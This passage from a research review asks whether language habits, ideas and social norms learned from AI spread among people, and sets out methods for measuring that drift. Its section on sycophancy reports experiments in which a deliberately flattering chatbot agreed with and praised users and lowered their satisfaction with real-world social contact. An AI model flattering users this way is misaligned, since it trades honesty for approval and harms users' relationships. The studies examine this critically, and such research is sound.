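The researchers therefore kept only podcast episodes in which at least two people took turns speaking, and which a program trained on human ratings classified as spontaneous. The raters had listened for signs such as hesitations, repetitions and filler words. This left 824,634 episodes, or about 737,000 hours. The researchers transcribed every episode with the same program, because a change of software can look like a change in speech. In YouTube's own transcripts, for example, "um" suddenly became more common around May 2020, probably because YouTube had switched to a program that wrote it down.

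To estimate how common "delve" would have been without ChatGPT, the researchers built a "synthetic control" from other words. They considered only words that ChatGPT neither overused nor underused, and excluded the 20 closest in meaning to "delve" because people might have used those less as they used "delve" more. From the rest, they chose the 100 words whose frequency had changed most similarly to that of "delve" in the six years before ChatGPT's release. They weighted these words so that their average frequency matched that of "delve" as closely as possible over those years, then tracked this average after the release. The estimated effect of ChatGPT is the difference between the actual frequency of "delve" and this average.

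| Type of podcast | "Delve" 13 to 18 months after the release | "Delve" in the last six months of data |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | 44% above expectation | 15% below |
| Education | 32% above | 11% below |
| Business | 31% above | 30% below |
| All topics | 9% above | 35% below |

As a check, the researchers repeated the calculation for each of the 100 comparison words, as if ChatGPT had favoured it. None departed from its expected trend as sharply as "delve" did in science and technology podcasts. The evidence is weaker for the other types of podcast, and in sports podcasts "delve" became slightly less common.

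Other words rose along with "delve". Of the 36 words in the top 1% of scores, 28 became more common than expected and eight became less common than expected. The typical word in this group peaked at about 50% above expectation, but the average change in trend was an extra 0.030 a year on a base-10 logarithmic scale, which amounts to only about 11% after 18 months.

A large percentage increase in a word's use can also be a small change in what listeners hear. Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, counted words in 1,326 episodes of conversational science and technology podcasts. "Delve" rose by about half, from 2.9 to 4.3 uses per million words. At 150 words a minute, a listener would go from hearing it once in about 38 hours to once in about 26.

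Anderson and colleagues provide a partial test of the larger study, with mixed results. The 20 AI-associated words they could track became about 23% more common overall, while synonyms hardly changed. But "realm" and "crucial", which chatbots also overuse, became significantly less common. The rise in "delve" was close to the larger study's estimate but could have been chance, since the word occurred only about 30 times before 2022 and 50 times after it. Some of the difference may also reflect the host and guests of one show, Lex Fridman's. The researchers took equal numbers of episodes from each podcast before and after 2022, but that show's episodes grew longer, and its share of all the words rose from about 21% to 31%.

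### Scripts, existing trends and copying between speakers

Some AI-written text probably remains in the podcasts. The program assessed spontaneity from about 12 minutes in the middle of each episode, but words were counted across the whole episode. An episode could therefore pass as spontaneous even if the host began by reading out an introduction drafted by ChatGPT.

Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of episodes had such an introduction and that these episodes were ten times as likely as others to contain "delve". The share of episodes containing the word would rise by 45%, even if nobody's spontaneous speech had changed. The later fall would also make sense, because OpenAI's newer models use "delve" much less, and GPT-5 uses it less than people do. Anderson and colleagues listened to a sample episode of each podcast to check that the conversation was unscripted, but they too could not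 remove every advertisement or prepared question.

Anderson and colleagues point out that some of the words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT, so chatbots may only have sped up an existing trend. Yakura and colleagues tested this by treating each of 28 earlier months as ChatGPT's release date. On average, the trend in the favoured words barely changed after these false dates but changed clearly after the real one. An existing trend is therefore unlikely to explain the whole rise, although ChatGPT may still have amplified changes that had begun without it.

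Speakers also copy one another. A guest who has never used a chatbot may pick up "meticulous" from a host who uses one every day. Such onward transmission would be consistent with AI influence, but podcast records cannot show how much of it took place. Anderson and colleagues say that measuring it would require following individual speakers for a long time and recording what they heard and which AI systems they used.

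Yakura and colleagues showed in an experiment that people can pick up words directly from a chatbot. They had 496 people play a game in which a chatbot described a picture in writing and the player had to find it among six. The researchers randomly chose which word the chatbot used from each of nine pairs of synonyms, such as "mug" and "cup". After 12 rounds and three minutes of unrelated puzzles, participants described new pictures aloud for a future player, with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and its synonym 23% of the time. Only 15 participants noticed anything about the chatbot's word choice.

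This is carryover, and most participants were unaware of it. But it occurred within one session, the later task closely resembled the game, and participants already knew both words. Nobody played with a human partner, so the experiment cannot show whether people copy a chatbot more or less than they copy each other.

In *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, Blevins (2026) analysed transcripts of real ChatGPT conversations and found that people adapted their style to the chatbot about as much as people adapt to one another, while the chatbot adapted to them far more. A chatbot therefore seems to influence its users' style during a conversation no more than another person would. It could still affect a language more than any one person could, because it talks to hundreds of millions of people and the words it uses unusually often are the same in many of those conversations.

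### What vocabulary says about norms

The speech studies show that people can pick up a habit from a chatbot without noticing and then use it with other people. They do not show that this also happens when the habit would leave someone else worse off or meet with disapproval. Saying "meticulous" instead of "careful" breaks no social norm, because hardly anyone thinks people ought to use either word and nobody loses anything by the change. Friends who would barely notice a new word might object at once to a new way of arguing or of refusing a favour. Anderson and colleagues worry that a chatbot's political and social values might "seep in" as its words do, but they did not test this.

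The decline of "delve" may be better evidence about norms than its rise. In abstracts on PubMed, a medical research database, its use fell from about 22 per million words in 2024 to about 15 in early 2025. By then, many people saw the word as a sign of AI writing. If speakers and writers dropped it because they expected others to think less of them, they were responding to the kind of expectation that supports a norm. But nobody asked them why they stopped, and newer models' word choices had also changed. Less contact with the word would more easily explain a return to its old level than a fall below it, so avoidance probably played some part. However, the estimate of how often the word would have been used without ChatGPT becomes less reliable with each year after ChatGPT's release.

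Drift is defined as a lasting change, so "delve" no longer qualifies. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" are better candidates because they remained more common than expected.

### Better ideas that resemble one another

Writers who take a chatbot's suggestions can end up with ideas that resemble other people's, even if they never use its characteristic words. In *Collective creativity in hybrid societies*, Youngblood, Mudd and colleagues (2026) review research on creativity in groups that include people and AI. They argue that researchers often confuse novelty (how far an idea departs from earlier ones) with diversity (how much the ideas in a set differ from one another). AI can increase novelty while reducing diversity, much as professional Go games became more original while corner sequences converged.

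One experiment in their review asked people to invent a toy using a brick and a fan. People who worked without AI all came up with different ideas. Among those who used ChatGPT, 94% of the ideas overlapped with others, and nine participants separately named their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle". Doshi and Hauser found the same pattern in short stories, which were individually more creative but more alike when written with AI. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a study of papers from a leading human–computer interaction conference, cites similar results for argumentative essays. It also cites an analysis of 880,000 texts in which language models made the writing more uniform but left the core content the same.

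Youngblood and colleagues attribute the similarity in users' ideas to their shared source. A chatbot gives everyone its most probable suggestions, so each user may get a better idea than they would have had alone, but many get nearly the same one. In one experiment the researchers review, each person's own ideas were about as varied with ChatGPT as with another tool, but ideas across the group were more alike.

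A change in how people write may add to the effect. For *Reactive Writers* (2026), researchers interviewed 19 people while they watched replays of their own writing sessions with an AI assistant. The writers had shifted from searching their memories for ideas to judging and developing what the assistant offered. In earlier experiments the paper cites, assistants with a built-in opinion changed what people wrote and what they believed afterwards, often without their noticing.

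Most of these studies combine work from people who never saw one another's ideas, so they can't show what happens when ideas circulate. Youngblood and colleagues describe an experiment in which stories passed through networks of people, AI agents or both. The AI-only networks had the most varied stories at first, but the stories in the mixed networks later became more varied because people kept parts that the AI agents tended to discard. Whether AI makes a culture more uniform may therefore depend on how many AI agents take part and whom they are connected to.

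According to research in the same review, more than half of new books released in 2025 involved AI assistance, up from almost none in 2022. New releases on Amazon roughly tripled and their average quality fell, but readers had more moderately good books to choose from, and economists estimated that the total benefit to readers rose by about 7%. As with the students' essays, this is evidence about what people publish with AI, and their own habits may not have changed.

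### When the chatbot is taken away

If people's ideas stay similar to one another after they stop using a chatbot, they have probably absorbed something from it. Two experiments tested this, with different results.

*When ChatGPT is gone* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) followed 61 students. On the first day, everyone did creative tasks alone, such as listing unusual uses for an everyday object. For the next five days, half of them could use ChatGPT. Everyone worked alone again on the seventh and thirtieth days. The students with ChatGPT did better while they had it, but most of this advantage disappeared once they no longer had access.

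The former ChatGPT users' ideas nevertheless remained more alike than the other group's. The researchers measured similarity by turning each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and calculating how closely the lists matched, with 1 for a perfect match. The two groups scored about the same on the first day, at 0.35 and 0.36. On the thirtieth day, the former ChatGPT users scored 0.39 and the others 0.33.

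More than three weeks without assigned use is a long washout period for research of this kind. But the students could have used chatbots on their own during that time, and the final test was a single task about a sponge. The sample was also small, at 31 people. Comparing every pair of them gives 465 comparisons, but each person's answers affect 30 of those, so the result can look more certain than it is.

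In *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs*, Kumar, Jordan and colleagues (2024) tested 460 people over a much shorter period. Participants listed unusual uses for three objects, such as a shoe or a tyre. Some saw seven ideas from a language model for each object, some saw seven general strategies for thinking of ideas, and the rest saw neither. After playing the computer game Snake for a minute, everyone listed uses for a new object without help.

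| Earlier help from AI | Variety of a person's ideas afterwards | Originality afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| List of ideas | no significant difference from people without help | no significant difference |
| List of strategies | significantly lower | significantly lower |

People who had seen strategies also produced ideas that resembled those of others in their group, while a list of ready-made ideas had no detectable lasting effect. One likely reason is that a strategy can be reused for different objects, whereas an unusual use for a shoe is little help with a bottle. However, the language model's strategies came from an established brainstorming technique, and no participants learned that technique from a book or a teacher. The lasting similarity may therefore have come from the technique rather than the AI.

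The results may differ because people learn general approaches more readily than particular answers. After five days with ChatGPT, the students may have learned its usual way of tackling such tasks, which people would not learn from a few minutes with a list of ideas. This is only a guess, because the experiments also differed in length, size and how participants used the AI. A larger trial with a month's washout would test this better.

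### Three weeks with a flattering chatbot

In Gallup's survey, young people who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness. Lonely people may turn to chatbots, chatbots may make people lonelier, or something else, such as a recent move to a new city, may lead to both. Gallup's researchers say their data cannot show what explains the correlation.

*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 3,075 participants on sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with and praise its users. The researchers assigned people to chatbots at random. The flattering chatbot actively supported whatever view the user expressed, while a neutral one presented several perspectives without taking sides. In two of the studies, a third chatbot questioned the user's reasoning. All three ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o.

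In the first study, 228 people described a personal problem and rated the kinds of support they would want from either someone close to them or an AI system. They wanted much more emotional support from people than from AI (a difference of 0.77 standard deviations) and more recognition of their strengths (0.64). They wanted about as much practical information from AI as from people.

The second study, with 391 people, found that a flattering chatbot provides much of what people look for in friends. Participants who discussed a problem with it gave it higher ratings than the neutral chatbot received, by 0.54 standard deviations for emotional support and 0.73 for recognition. They did not find it significantly more informative.

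In the third study, 592 people named a person they would normally confide in, discussed a problem with one of the two chatbots, and then imagined talking to that person about it. Those who had used the flattering chatbot expected to need slightly more effort to make themselves understood (0.18 standard deviations) and were more likely to feel they had already talked about the problem enough (0.26).

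In the fourth study, the three-week trial, Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 American adults to the flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations with it about personal matters, such as whether to end a friendship. By the end, people with the flattering chatbot were nearly as willing to ask it for advice as to ask close friends and family.

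| Outcome | Flattering chatbot compared with neutral |
|---|---|
| Preference for close others over the chatbot as a source of advice | 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale |
| Satisfaction with real-world social contact | 5.51 against 5.70 out of 7 |
| Time spent with other people | no detectable difference |
| Feeling understood by other people | no detectable difference |
| Intellectual humility | no detectable difference |

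The difference in satisfaction is about 0.2 standard deviations. In a random pair with one person from each group, the one with the flattering chatbot would be less satisfied about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the chatbots had the same effect. The researchers think people became less satisfied because the chatbot made them feel almost as well understood as their friends did. Their statistical analysis fits this explanation but does not prove it, since they did not separately vary how well understood people felt.

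It is also unclear whether flattery lowered satisfaction or the neutral chatbot raised it, because the researchers asked about satisfaction only in the middle surveys, which the group without a chatbot did not take. The neutral chatbot was unusual because a second step removed approving language from its answers. The chatbots most people use probably fall between the neutral and flattering ones.

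In the fifth study, 500 people tried all three chatbots without knowing which was which, and 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best or was the easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice. If people can choose their chatbot's manner, many will choose flattery, which lowered satisfaction in the trial.

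These experiments provide good evidence that a flattering chatbot can change what people expect and feel about others, but much less evidence that it changes how people treat them. Participants expected a talk with a friend to take more effort, but the researchers did not observe any such talk. In the trial, people were less satisfied with their social lives but reported spending as much time with others as before. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, those who discussed a conflict once with a flattering chatbot blamed the other person no more than those who used a neutral one. The experiment with supervisors' emails comes closer to measuring behavior, although the subordinate was imaginary.

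Changed expectations could still matter for norms. Someone who gets instant agreement from a chatbot every evening may come to think that a good friend should agree too, and may see honest criticism as disloyal. If enough people thought this and knew that others did, the norms of friendship would have changed. Ibrahim and colleagues asked people how much effort they expected a conversation with a friend to take, not what they thought friends owe each other. The trial also had no washout period and did not include the participants' friends, who would have been the first to notice being treated differently.

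## How drift could be measured

To show drift, researchers would have to follow a habit from an AI system to its users, then to people who never dealt with the system, and wait to see whether it lasts. The experiments described so far each cover part of this route. Harrell and Traeger, for example, tested people with a human partner but did not wait, while Liu and colleagues waited but tested people working alone. A complete study would take five steps:

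1. Record each person's exposure: which AI system, in what role, and for how long.
2. Measure how closely the person's behaviour resembles the system's, before and after exposure.
3. Observe the person with a human partner and no AI.
4. Repeat the test after a washout period.
5. Test people who have dealt with the exposed person but not with the system.

Each step also needs a comparison group, because people change for many reasons besides AI.

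### Recording exposure

The easiest method is to ask people how much they use AI, but their answers can mislead. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for two weeks or one day. Two weeks after the experiment, the two-week group reported spending 0.43 standard deviations less time with AI than the one-day group. But the usage records that 326 participants shared showed no significant difference.

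In the same experiment, giving up AI reduced loneliness more among people who had had a ChatGPT account for longer, but their usual daily time on it made no difference. Researchers should therefore record how many months people have used AI as well as how many hours they use it each day.

The content of conversations can show what role the system played. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) describes how software classified more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations without anyone reading them. Similar software could separate conversations in which the system advised a negotiator from those in which it played the opponent. Access is difficult because, as Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) note in *Long-term Measurements*, companies own most of these records, although some users now donate theirs to research. They also warn that people may use a chatbot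 differently when they know researchers are logging what they write.

### Agreement with a machine's choices

The network-puzzle experiment included a measure of likeness called behavioural congruency. At each point in a player's route, the researchers asked what three trained machines would have done next. Machine *k* gives each available move *a* a value, *Q*ₖ(*a*), which estimates the points that will follow, and chooses the move with the highest value. The machines' joint prediction is the majority choice:

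*m*ₖ,ₜ = the move *a* with the highest *Q*ₖ(*a*), given the player's own moves before *t*

*m*ₜ = the most common of *m*₁,ₜ, *m*₂,ₜ and *m*₃,ₜ

A player's move *h*ₜ scores 1 if it equals *m*ₜ and 0 if it does not. Over *T* moves,

congruency = (1/*T*) Σ [*h*ₜ = *m*ₜ]

A player who matches the prediction on seven of ten moves scores 0.7. For each move, the machines start from the player's current position, so one early mistake does not make every later move a mismatch.

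*Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* reports that the odds of a participant's actions matching the machine's were about three times as high in populations that began with machines as in human-only ones in the second generation, and still 1.9 times as high in the fifth. But the one participant who found the better strategy unaided also had a high congruency score, so a high score doesn't show that someone learned from the machine.

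Bargaining needs a looser version of this score, since an AI agent may respond to the same offer in several ways. Researchers could run the agent ten times on the conversation so far. If it announced its future concessions in eight of the runs, a person who did the same would score 0.8 for that turn. For conversation in general, researchers could use the tactic profiles from the Diplomacy study for the same purpose. The Herfindahl–Hirschman index, Hill numbers and Jensen–Shannon divergence describe how a whole population's choices have changed, so they complement individual scores.

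### What people do and what they approve of

A buyer can start to bargain like a machine while everyone in her trade still thinks this improper, so norms need to be measured separately from behaviour. In *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games* (2013), Krupka and Weber did this by asking people to read about a situation and rate every possible action on a four-point scale from "very socially inappropriate" to "very socially appropriate". Participants earned money by matching other people's ratings, which gave them a reason to report what they thought the group believed rather than their own opinion.

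Krupka and Weber convert the ratings into a number, *N*, between −1 and 1, and assume that people weigh it against money. The value of action *a* to a person is

*u*(*a*) = *V*(*π*(*a*)) + *γN*(*a*)

where *π*(*a*) is the money the action brings, *V* is what that money is worth to the person, and *γ* is how much the person cares about acting appropriately.

Suppose someone can keep $10 or share it equally with a stranger, and values each dollar at 1. Let *γ* be how much they care about following norms. If sharing has an appropriateness rating of 0.9 and keeping everything has a rating of −0.8, they share when 5 + 0.9*γ* is greater than 10 − 0.8*γ*, which means *γ* is above about 2.9. If the rating for keeping everything later rises to −0.2, they share only when *γ* is above about 4.5. People with a *γ* between 2.9 and 4.5 would therefore stop sharing, even though the money at stake and their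 concern for norms had not changed. Krupka and Weber estimated that their participants would give up roughly $5 to act appropriately rather than inappropriately.

Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton (2015), in *Identifying social norms using coordination games*, found that people who give money, people who receive it and outsiders produce much the same ratings. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) applies the coordination-game method to language models that act on someone's behalf, including in the ultimatum game, and treats the most common rating as the norm. To study drift, researchers should report all the ratings. If the share of people who call a low offer "very inappropriate" fell from 60% to 45%, the most common rating might stay the same while the norm weakened.

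Mutzner and colleagues used ratings of five contribution levels to calculate a slope, which measures how much more acceptable people find a contribution as it gets larger. A flatter slope after exposure would suggest that people saw less difference between generous and stingy contributions, even if their average rating had not changed.

When researchers pay participants to match each other's answers, participants may agree on an old norm because it is the obvious answer, even if most of them have privately dropped it. They also have a reason to ask a chatbot, since *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025) reports that language models guess ratings of social norms better than most individuals do. Researchers should therefore supervise the test and also ask participants, without paying them to match others, what they themselves approve of.

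Researchers can also ask people what they expect others to do. Combining these answers with the offers people actually make helps distinguish a change in tactics from a change in norms.

| Offers to human partners | What people expect others to offer | What people think others approve of | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| lower | unchanged | unchanged | a new tactic, or a passing mood |
| lower | lower | unchanged | people have lost confidence that others conform |
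| lower | lower | lower offers now acceptable | the norm has changed |
| unchanged | lower | lower offers now acceptable | the norm has weakened, but habit persists |

### Human partners and the washout period

To test carryover, researchers should pair exposed people with strangers in a task that doesn't look like a continuation of the earlier one. Someone who bargained with an AI agent over a lathe could divide a bonus with another participant a day later. The test should take place where nobody can consult a chatbot, and the partner should not know who has used AI. Participants must also believe that their partner is human. In the public goods experiment by Mutzner and colleagues, 18.6% of participants had doubted at some point whether their group was as described.

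A washout period is difficult because people have to give up something useful. Zhao and colleagues offered participants $40 a week to abstain and installed a browser extension that blocked 36 AI services. The extension could also detect ChatGPT messages sent from participants' other devices. Even so, among those assigned to abstain for two weeks who finished the study, only 81% complied fully. The researchers had excluded anyone unwilling to stop for that payment, so the sample may have lacked the people most attached to AI.

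Participants also drop out, and dropout rates may differ between groups. In the same study, 14% of the two-week group and 26% of the one-day group did not complete the final survey of the main experiment. Longer studies lose more participants. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI, a service for talking to artificial characters, for about a year and kept 439 of 1,182. Among those who remained in the study, 108 had stopped using chatbots. They chose to stop, perhaps because their lives had changed in other ways, which makes them a poor washout group.

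### Whether a habit follows social ties

A rise in the number of users does not show that people are learning from one another. Researchers once took an S-shaped curve, slow at first, then steep, then flat, as a sign of social learning. Whiten and Rutz (2025) explain in *The growing methodological toolkit for identifying and studying social learning and culture* that other processes can produce the same shape, and that social learning does not always produce it.

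Biologists instead use network-based diffusion analysis, which tests whether a behaviour spreads along social ties. In a simple version, the rate at which person *i* takes up a tactic is

rate = *λ*₀(1 + *s* Σ *a*ᵢⱼ*z*ⱼ)

Here *λ*₀ is the rate for someone with no contacts who use the tactic, *a*ᵢⱼ is the strength of the tie between *i* and *j*, *z*ⱼ is 1 if *j* already uses the tactic and 0 if not, and *s* is the strength of social transmission. If *s* is zero, ties don't affect the rate.

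Suppose *s* is 2 and every tie has a strength of 1. Someone with two colleagues who use the tactic adopts it at 1 + 2 × 2 = 5 times the basic rate. If the only other people yet to adopt it are four with no such colleagues, the first person has a 5/(5 + 4), or 56%, chance of adopting it next. Without social transmission, that chance would be 20%. Researchers can estimate *s* by comparing the actual order of adoption with such predictions, even without exact dates.

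Whiten and Rutz describe how biologists used this method to study humpback whales that slap the water with their tails while feeding. Over 26 years, the habit spread from one or two whales to 241 of the 653 that researchers could identify, and it spread between whales that spent time together.

Coworkers are connected in several ways. *Network-based diffusion analysis reveals context-specific dominance of dance communication in foraging honeybees* uses a version of the method that compares several networks within one model. For the buyer's trade, one network could link people who negotiate together, and another could link people who use the same AI system. If only the second network predicted who announced their concessions, people would probably be learning the habit from the system rather than from each other.

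The basic method assumes that the network stays fixed. It also usually treats a behaviour as a simple contagion, in which each additional contact increases the rate of adoption by the same amount. *Analysing the Social Spread of Behaviour* (2020) extends the method to cases where the increase varies, as it would under conformity.

A larger problem is that friends and colleagues are alike before they influence one another. *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2010) shows that data on who knows whom and who does what cannot in general separate this similarity, called homophily, from influence without strong assumptions. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) adds that connected people also share surroundings. For example, two buyers at one firm may both start making low offers because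 their budget has been cut.

Experimenters can avoid much of this by deciding who meets whom. In *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*, Suri and Watts (2011) placed artificial players who always contributed everything into networks of people. In one series they put four of these players in two adjacent pairs, so that some people were direct neighbours of an artificial player and others were further away. A change among people two steps away could only have reached them through another person. In *Low-cost, high-impact altruistic punishment promotes cooperation cascades in human social networks*, Bond (2019) found that cooperation spreads between people in laboratory games, and that it spreads further when players can punish each other heavily at little cost to themselves. The same analysis could track whether low offers spread from people who had practised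 with an AI agent.

### Attributing a change to AI

If offers fall after a firm adopts AI, they might have fallen anyway. The usual remedy is to subtract the change in a comparison group:

effect = (exposed after − exposed before) − (comparison after − comparison before)

This works only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the AI. Researchers can't observe that, but they can check whether the groups were changing at the same rate before the AI was introduced.

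The best comparison assigns access to AI at random. Where that is impossible, researchers can use staggered release dates. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents who received an AI assistant at different times, using those still waiting as the comparison group. This method can underestimate drift if early users pass a habit to colleagues who are still waiting, because both groups then change. Researchers could reduce this problem by introducing the system office by office.

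Outages show whether users have learned anything from an assistant. When the assistant stopped working, the support agents were still more productive than before they had it. This suggests they had learned, since they couldn't delegate to it during the outage. But outages are usually too short to show that a habit lasts.

Government bans sometimes interrupt access to AI for longer. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on 1 April 2023, and *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared more than 8,000 programmers in Italy, Austria and France. Among programmers who listed an employer or other organisation, the daily chance of publishing a new software release fell by 1.2 percentage points in Italy relative to the other countries, about half the usual rate of 2.4%. The effect disappeared after two working days, and the study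 found no effect on programmers' total activity or among those who listed no organisation.

During the ban, Italians made more use of tools for bypassing internet blocks. A ban that people can evade is a poor washout period, because some people who seem to have stopped using AI are still using it.

Taking AI away also measures something different from introducing it. If years of chatbot use had permanently lowered people's offers, those who gave up chatbots for two weeks would still make offers as low as those who kept using them, and the comparison would show no effect because the change had lasted. Experiments like that of Zhao and colleagues are better at finding effects that depend on current use. To detect lasting drift, researchers need people who have never used the system, or measurements taken before people started using it.

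### Selection, hidden help and changing models

People who choose to use AI may have already differed from others before they started, as may heavy chatbot users. Measuring a buyer's offers before she tries an AI negotiation coach helps account for this, but not if she was already becoming tougher.

Hidden AI use can distort the results in either direction. If exposed people secretly consult a chatbot during the later test, researchers could mistake delegation for carryover. If people in the comparison group use AI, the difference between the groups shrinks. For example, if the true effect on offers is −3 points, but a fifth of the comparison group secretly uses the same system and changes just as much, the researchers would measure a difference of only −2.4 points.

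*Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants could press a button to consult a language model. The researchers measured use by counting presses for some participants and by self-report for others. A similar button in a bargaining study would show when people consulted the system provided, but not when they sought help on their own phones.

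A common cause is harder to rule out. A recession might lead firms to buy AI agents and also make their staff less generous. Experiments on animals suggest a way to rule out such causes. Whiten and Rutz describe how researchers caught wild great tits and trained them to open a feeder by pushing either its blue side to the right or its pink side to the left. After the birds were released, each technique spread through the population where it had been introduced and persisted into the next season. Researchers could likewise give some firms an agent that announces three price cuts and others an agent that announces four. If people who had never used either agent adopted the number used around them, a recession could not explain it.

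The AI systems also change. *AI Behavioral Science* (2026), a research agenda, lists "a subject that changes between tests" among the problems of measuring AI behaviour. A company may replace a model halfway through a study, or train the next one on conversations with the study's participants. The participants and the model would then become more alike even if only the model had changed. Researchers should therefore keep a fixed copy of the version people first used and compare everyone with it. Yasseri and colleagues recommend tracking people, machines and their interaction together over time, which would also show how much each was adapting to the other.

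### An invented example

Suppose researchers randomly assign people to bargain with an AI agent for a month or to have no contact with it. Before and after that month, everyone plays the ultimatum game with a human stranger and decides how many of 100 points to offer. They play again after a one-month washout period. The researchers also test people who have never used the agent but have since bargained with members of each group.

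| Measurement | Exposed group | Comparison group | Effect of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average offer before | 45 | 45 | |
| Average offer after | 41 | 44 | −3 |
| After the washout period | | | −2 |
| Offers by their later partners | | | −0.5 |

The exposed group's offers fell by 4 points and the comparison group's fell by 1, so the effect of exposure is −3 points. Two points of that drop remained after the washout. Partners of exposed people offered half a point less than partners of the comparison group, so the partners took on 0.5/2 = 0.25 of the lasting change.

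In a simple linear model, each person passes on a quarter of their change to each new partner. If everyone has three new partners, the total change in each round of partners is 3 × 0.25 = 0.75 times the total in the round before, so the effect fades. With five new partners each, the multiplier is 1.25 and the effect grows.

Even then, the change in each person gets smaller with each round. After three rounds with five partners each, one exposed person's influence has reached 125 people in the last round, and each of their offers has fallen by about 0.03 points. For the change to be noticeable, the same people would have to meet several others with the habit. Under the conformity model described earlier, such small changes might disappear until enough people shared them.

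The multiplier also depends on when the partners met the exposed group. If they met before the washout, when the effect was still −3, each partner took on only 0.5/3, or 0.17, of the change. Five partners would then give a multiplier of 0.83, so the effect would fade.

### Why spread is harder to detect than learning

Suppose individual offers have a standard deviation, *σ*, of 10 points. Researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of size *δ*, using the usual 5% threshold for significance. The number of people they need in each group is

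*n* = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²*σ*²/*δ*²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of success. Because *δ* is squared, an effect one-sixth as large requires 36 times as many people. The last two columns of the table allow for the dropout rates in the ChatGPT experiment and the Character.AI survey.

| Effect to detect | People needed per group | Recruits if 20% drop out | Recruits if 63% drop out |
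|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points, straight after exposure | 175 | 220 | 470 |
| 2 points, after the washout | 390 | 490 | 1,060 |
| 0.5 points, among partners | 6,270 | 7,840 | 16,900 |

Zhao and colleagues planned their sample to detect an effect of 0.3 standard deviations, which is 3 points in this example. To detect the change among partners, researchers would need about 20 times that experiment's 625 participants. A population could easily change by half a point without researchers detecting it in a study of ordinary size.

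Finding the effect would show that the habit had spread to partners, but not whether it would grow or die out. With 6,270 people per group, the 95% confidence interval around −0.5 would run from about −0.85 to −0.15. Even if the researchers knew the lasting effect of −2 exactly, the multiplier for three partners could then be anywhere from about 0.2 (dying out) to 1.3 (growing).

The real numbers could be worse. Partners of the same person tend to resemble one another, so three of them give less information than three unrelated people. The partners must also have avoided the AI system, and people who have are becoming rare. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites surveys in which about a quarter of American adults and more than half of British adults said they used AI daily.

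Better designs can reduce the sample needed. If people's offers before and after exposure correlate at 0.7, adjusting for the earlier offers cuts the required sample by about half. Researchers can also expose whole groups, so that each outsider meets several carriers and changes more. The group then becomes the unit of analysis, and simulation is a better way to estimate the required sample than the formula above. The network-puzzle researchers simulated their experiment in advance and found that with 15 populations of each kind, they would detect the predicted lasting benefit in 957 of 1,000 simulated samples.

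Near-zero effects also make it hard to choose a sample size. Mutzner and colleagues had planned to base theirs on a pilot study, but the pilot effects were so small that the formula gave an unrealistically large number. They instead aimed for a sample large enough to detect changes that would matter in practice. Studies of onward transmission will often have to do the same and state how large an effect they can rule out.

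### Existing panels and proposals

Existing studies already use parts of this scheme. The Character.AI survey measured the same people twice, and the ChatGPT experiment combined random assignment, usage records and a later follow-up. But neither study tested users' friends or colleagues. Including even one regular contact per participant would in principle let researchers detect drift spreading from users to other people.

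Measuring drift in norms requires a baseline from before AI became common, and such baselines are scarce. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* uses ratings that 555 Americans gave in January 2023, less than two months after ChatGPT's release. They rated 37 everyday behaviours in each of 15 situations on a scale from 0 to 9. Researchers could repeat the survey, but the average rating for one behaviour in one situation typically has a standard error of 0.32, so it would have to change by about 0.9 points to be distinguishable from sampling error. Averages over many situations could reveal smaller shifts. A repeat survey would show whether norms had changed since 2023, but not whether AI was the cause.

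Mitchell and colleagues propose a broader programme that would collect conversations spanning months or years, measure how users change, and develop training methods that take those changes into account. It would combine controlled trials, which can identify causes but usually last only weeks, with field records, which show natural behaviour but seldom identify causes. They also suggest simulating users to study dangerous situations safely. However, simulations cannot show how far real people's norms have drifted, and Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that simulations become less realistic over longer periods.

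Long-term monitoring would intrude on people's lives. Someone who agrees to share chats about work may later write about an illness or a divorce. Mitchell and colleagues therefore recommend privacy-preserving methods and consent that people can revise as a study goes on. A study of how drift spreads from users to the people they interact with would need consent from those people too, who may never have chosen to deal with AI.

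### Drift and harm

Whether a fall in offers from 45 to 41 points is a harm depends on what one values. Suppose responders rejected 5% of offers before and 8% afterwards. Proposers' average earnings would rise from 52.3 to 54.3 points, responders' would fall from 42.8 to 37.7, and their combined earnings would fall by 3 points per game. Someone who cares about total earnings would object to that loss, someone who cares about equality would object more to the wider gap, and someone who thinks proposers were too generous before might not object at all.

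To call drift harmful, researchers need a standard of what is good for people and a way to weigh gains for some against losses for others. *AI Behavioral Science* suggests drawing such standards from welfare economics and other social sciences. Mitchell and colleagues point to established well-being questionnaires, which cover satisfaction, personal growth and a sense of purpose.

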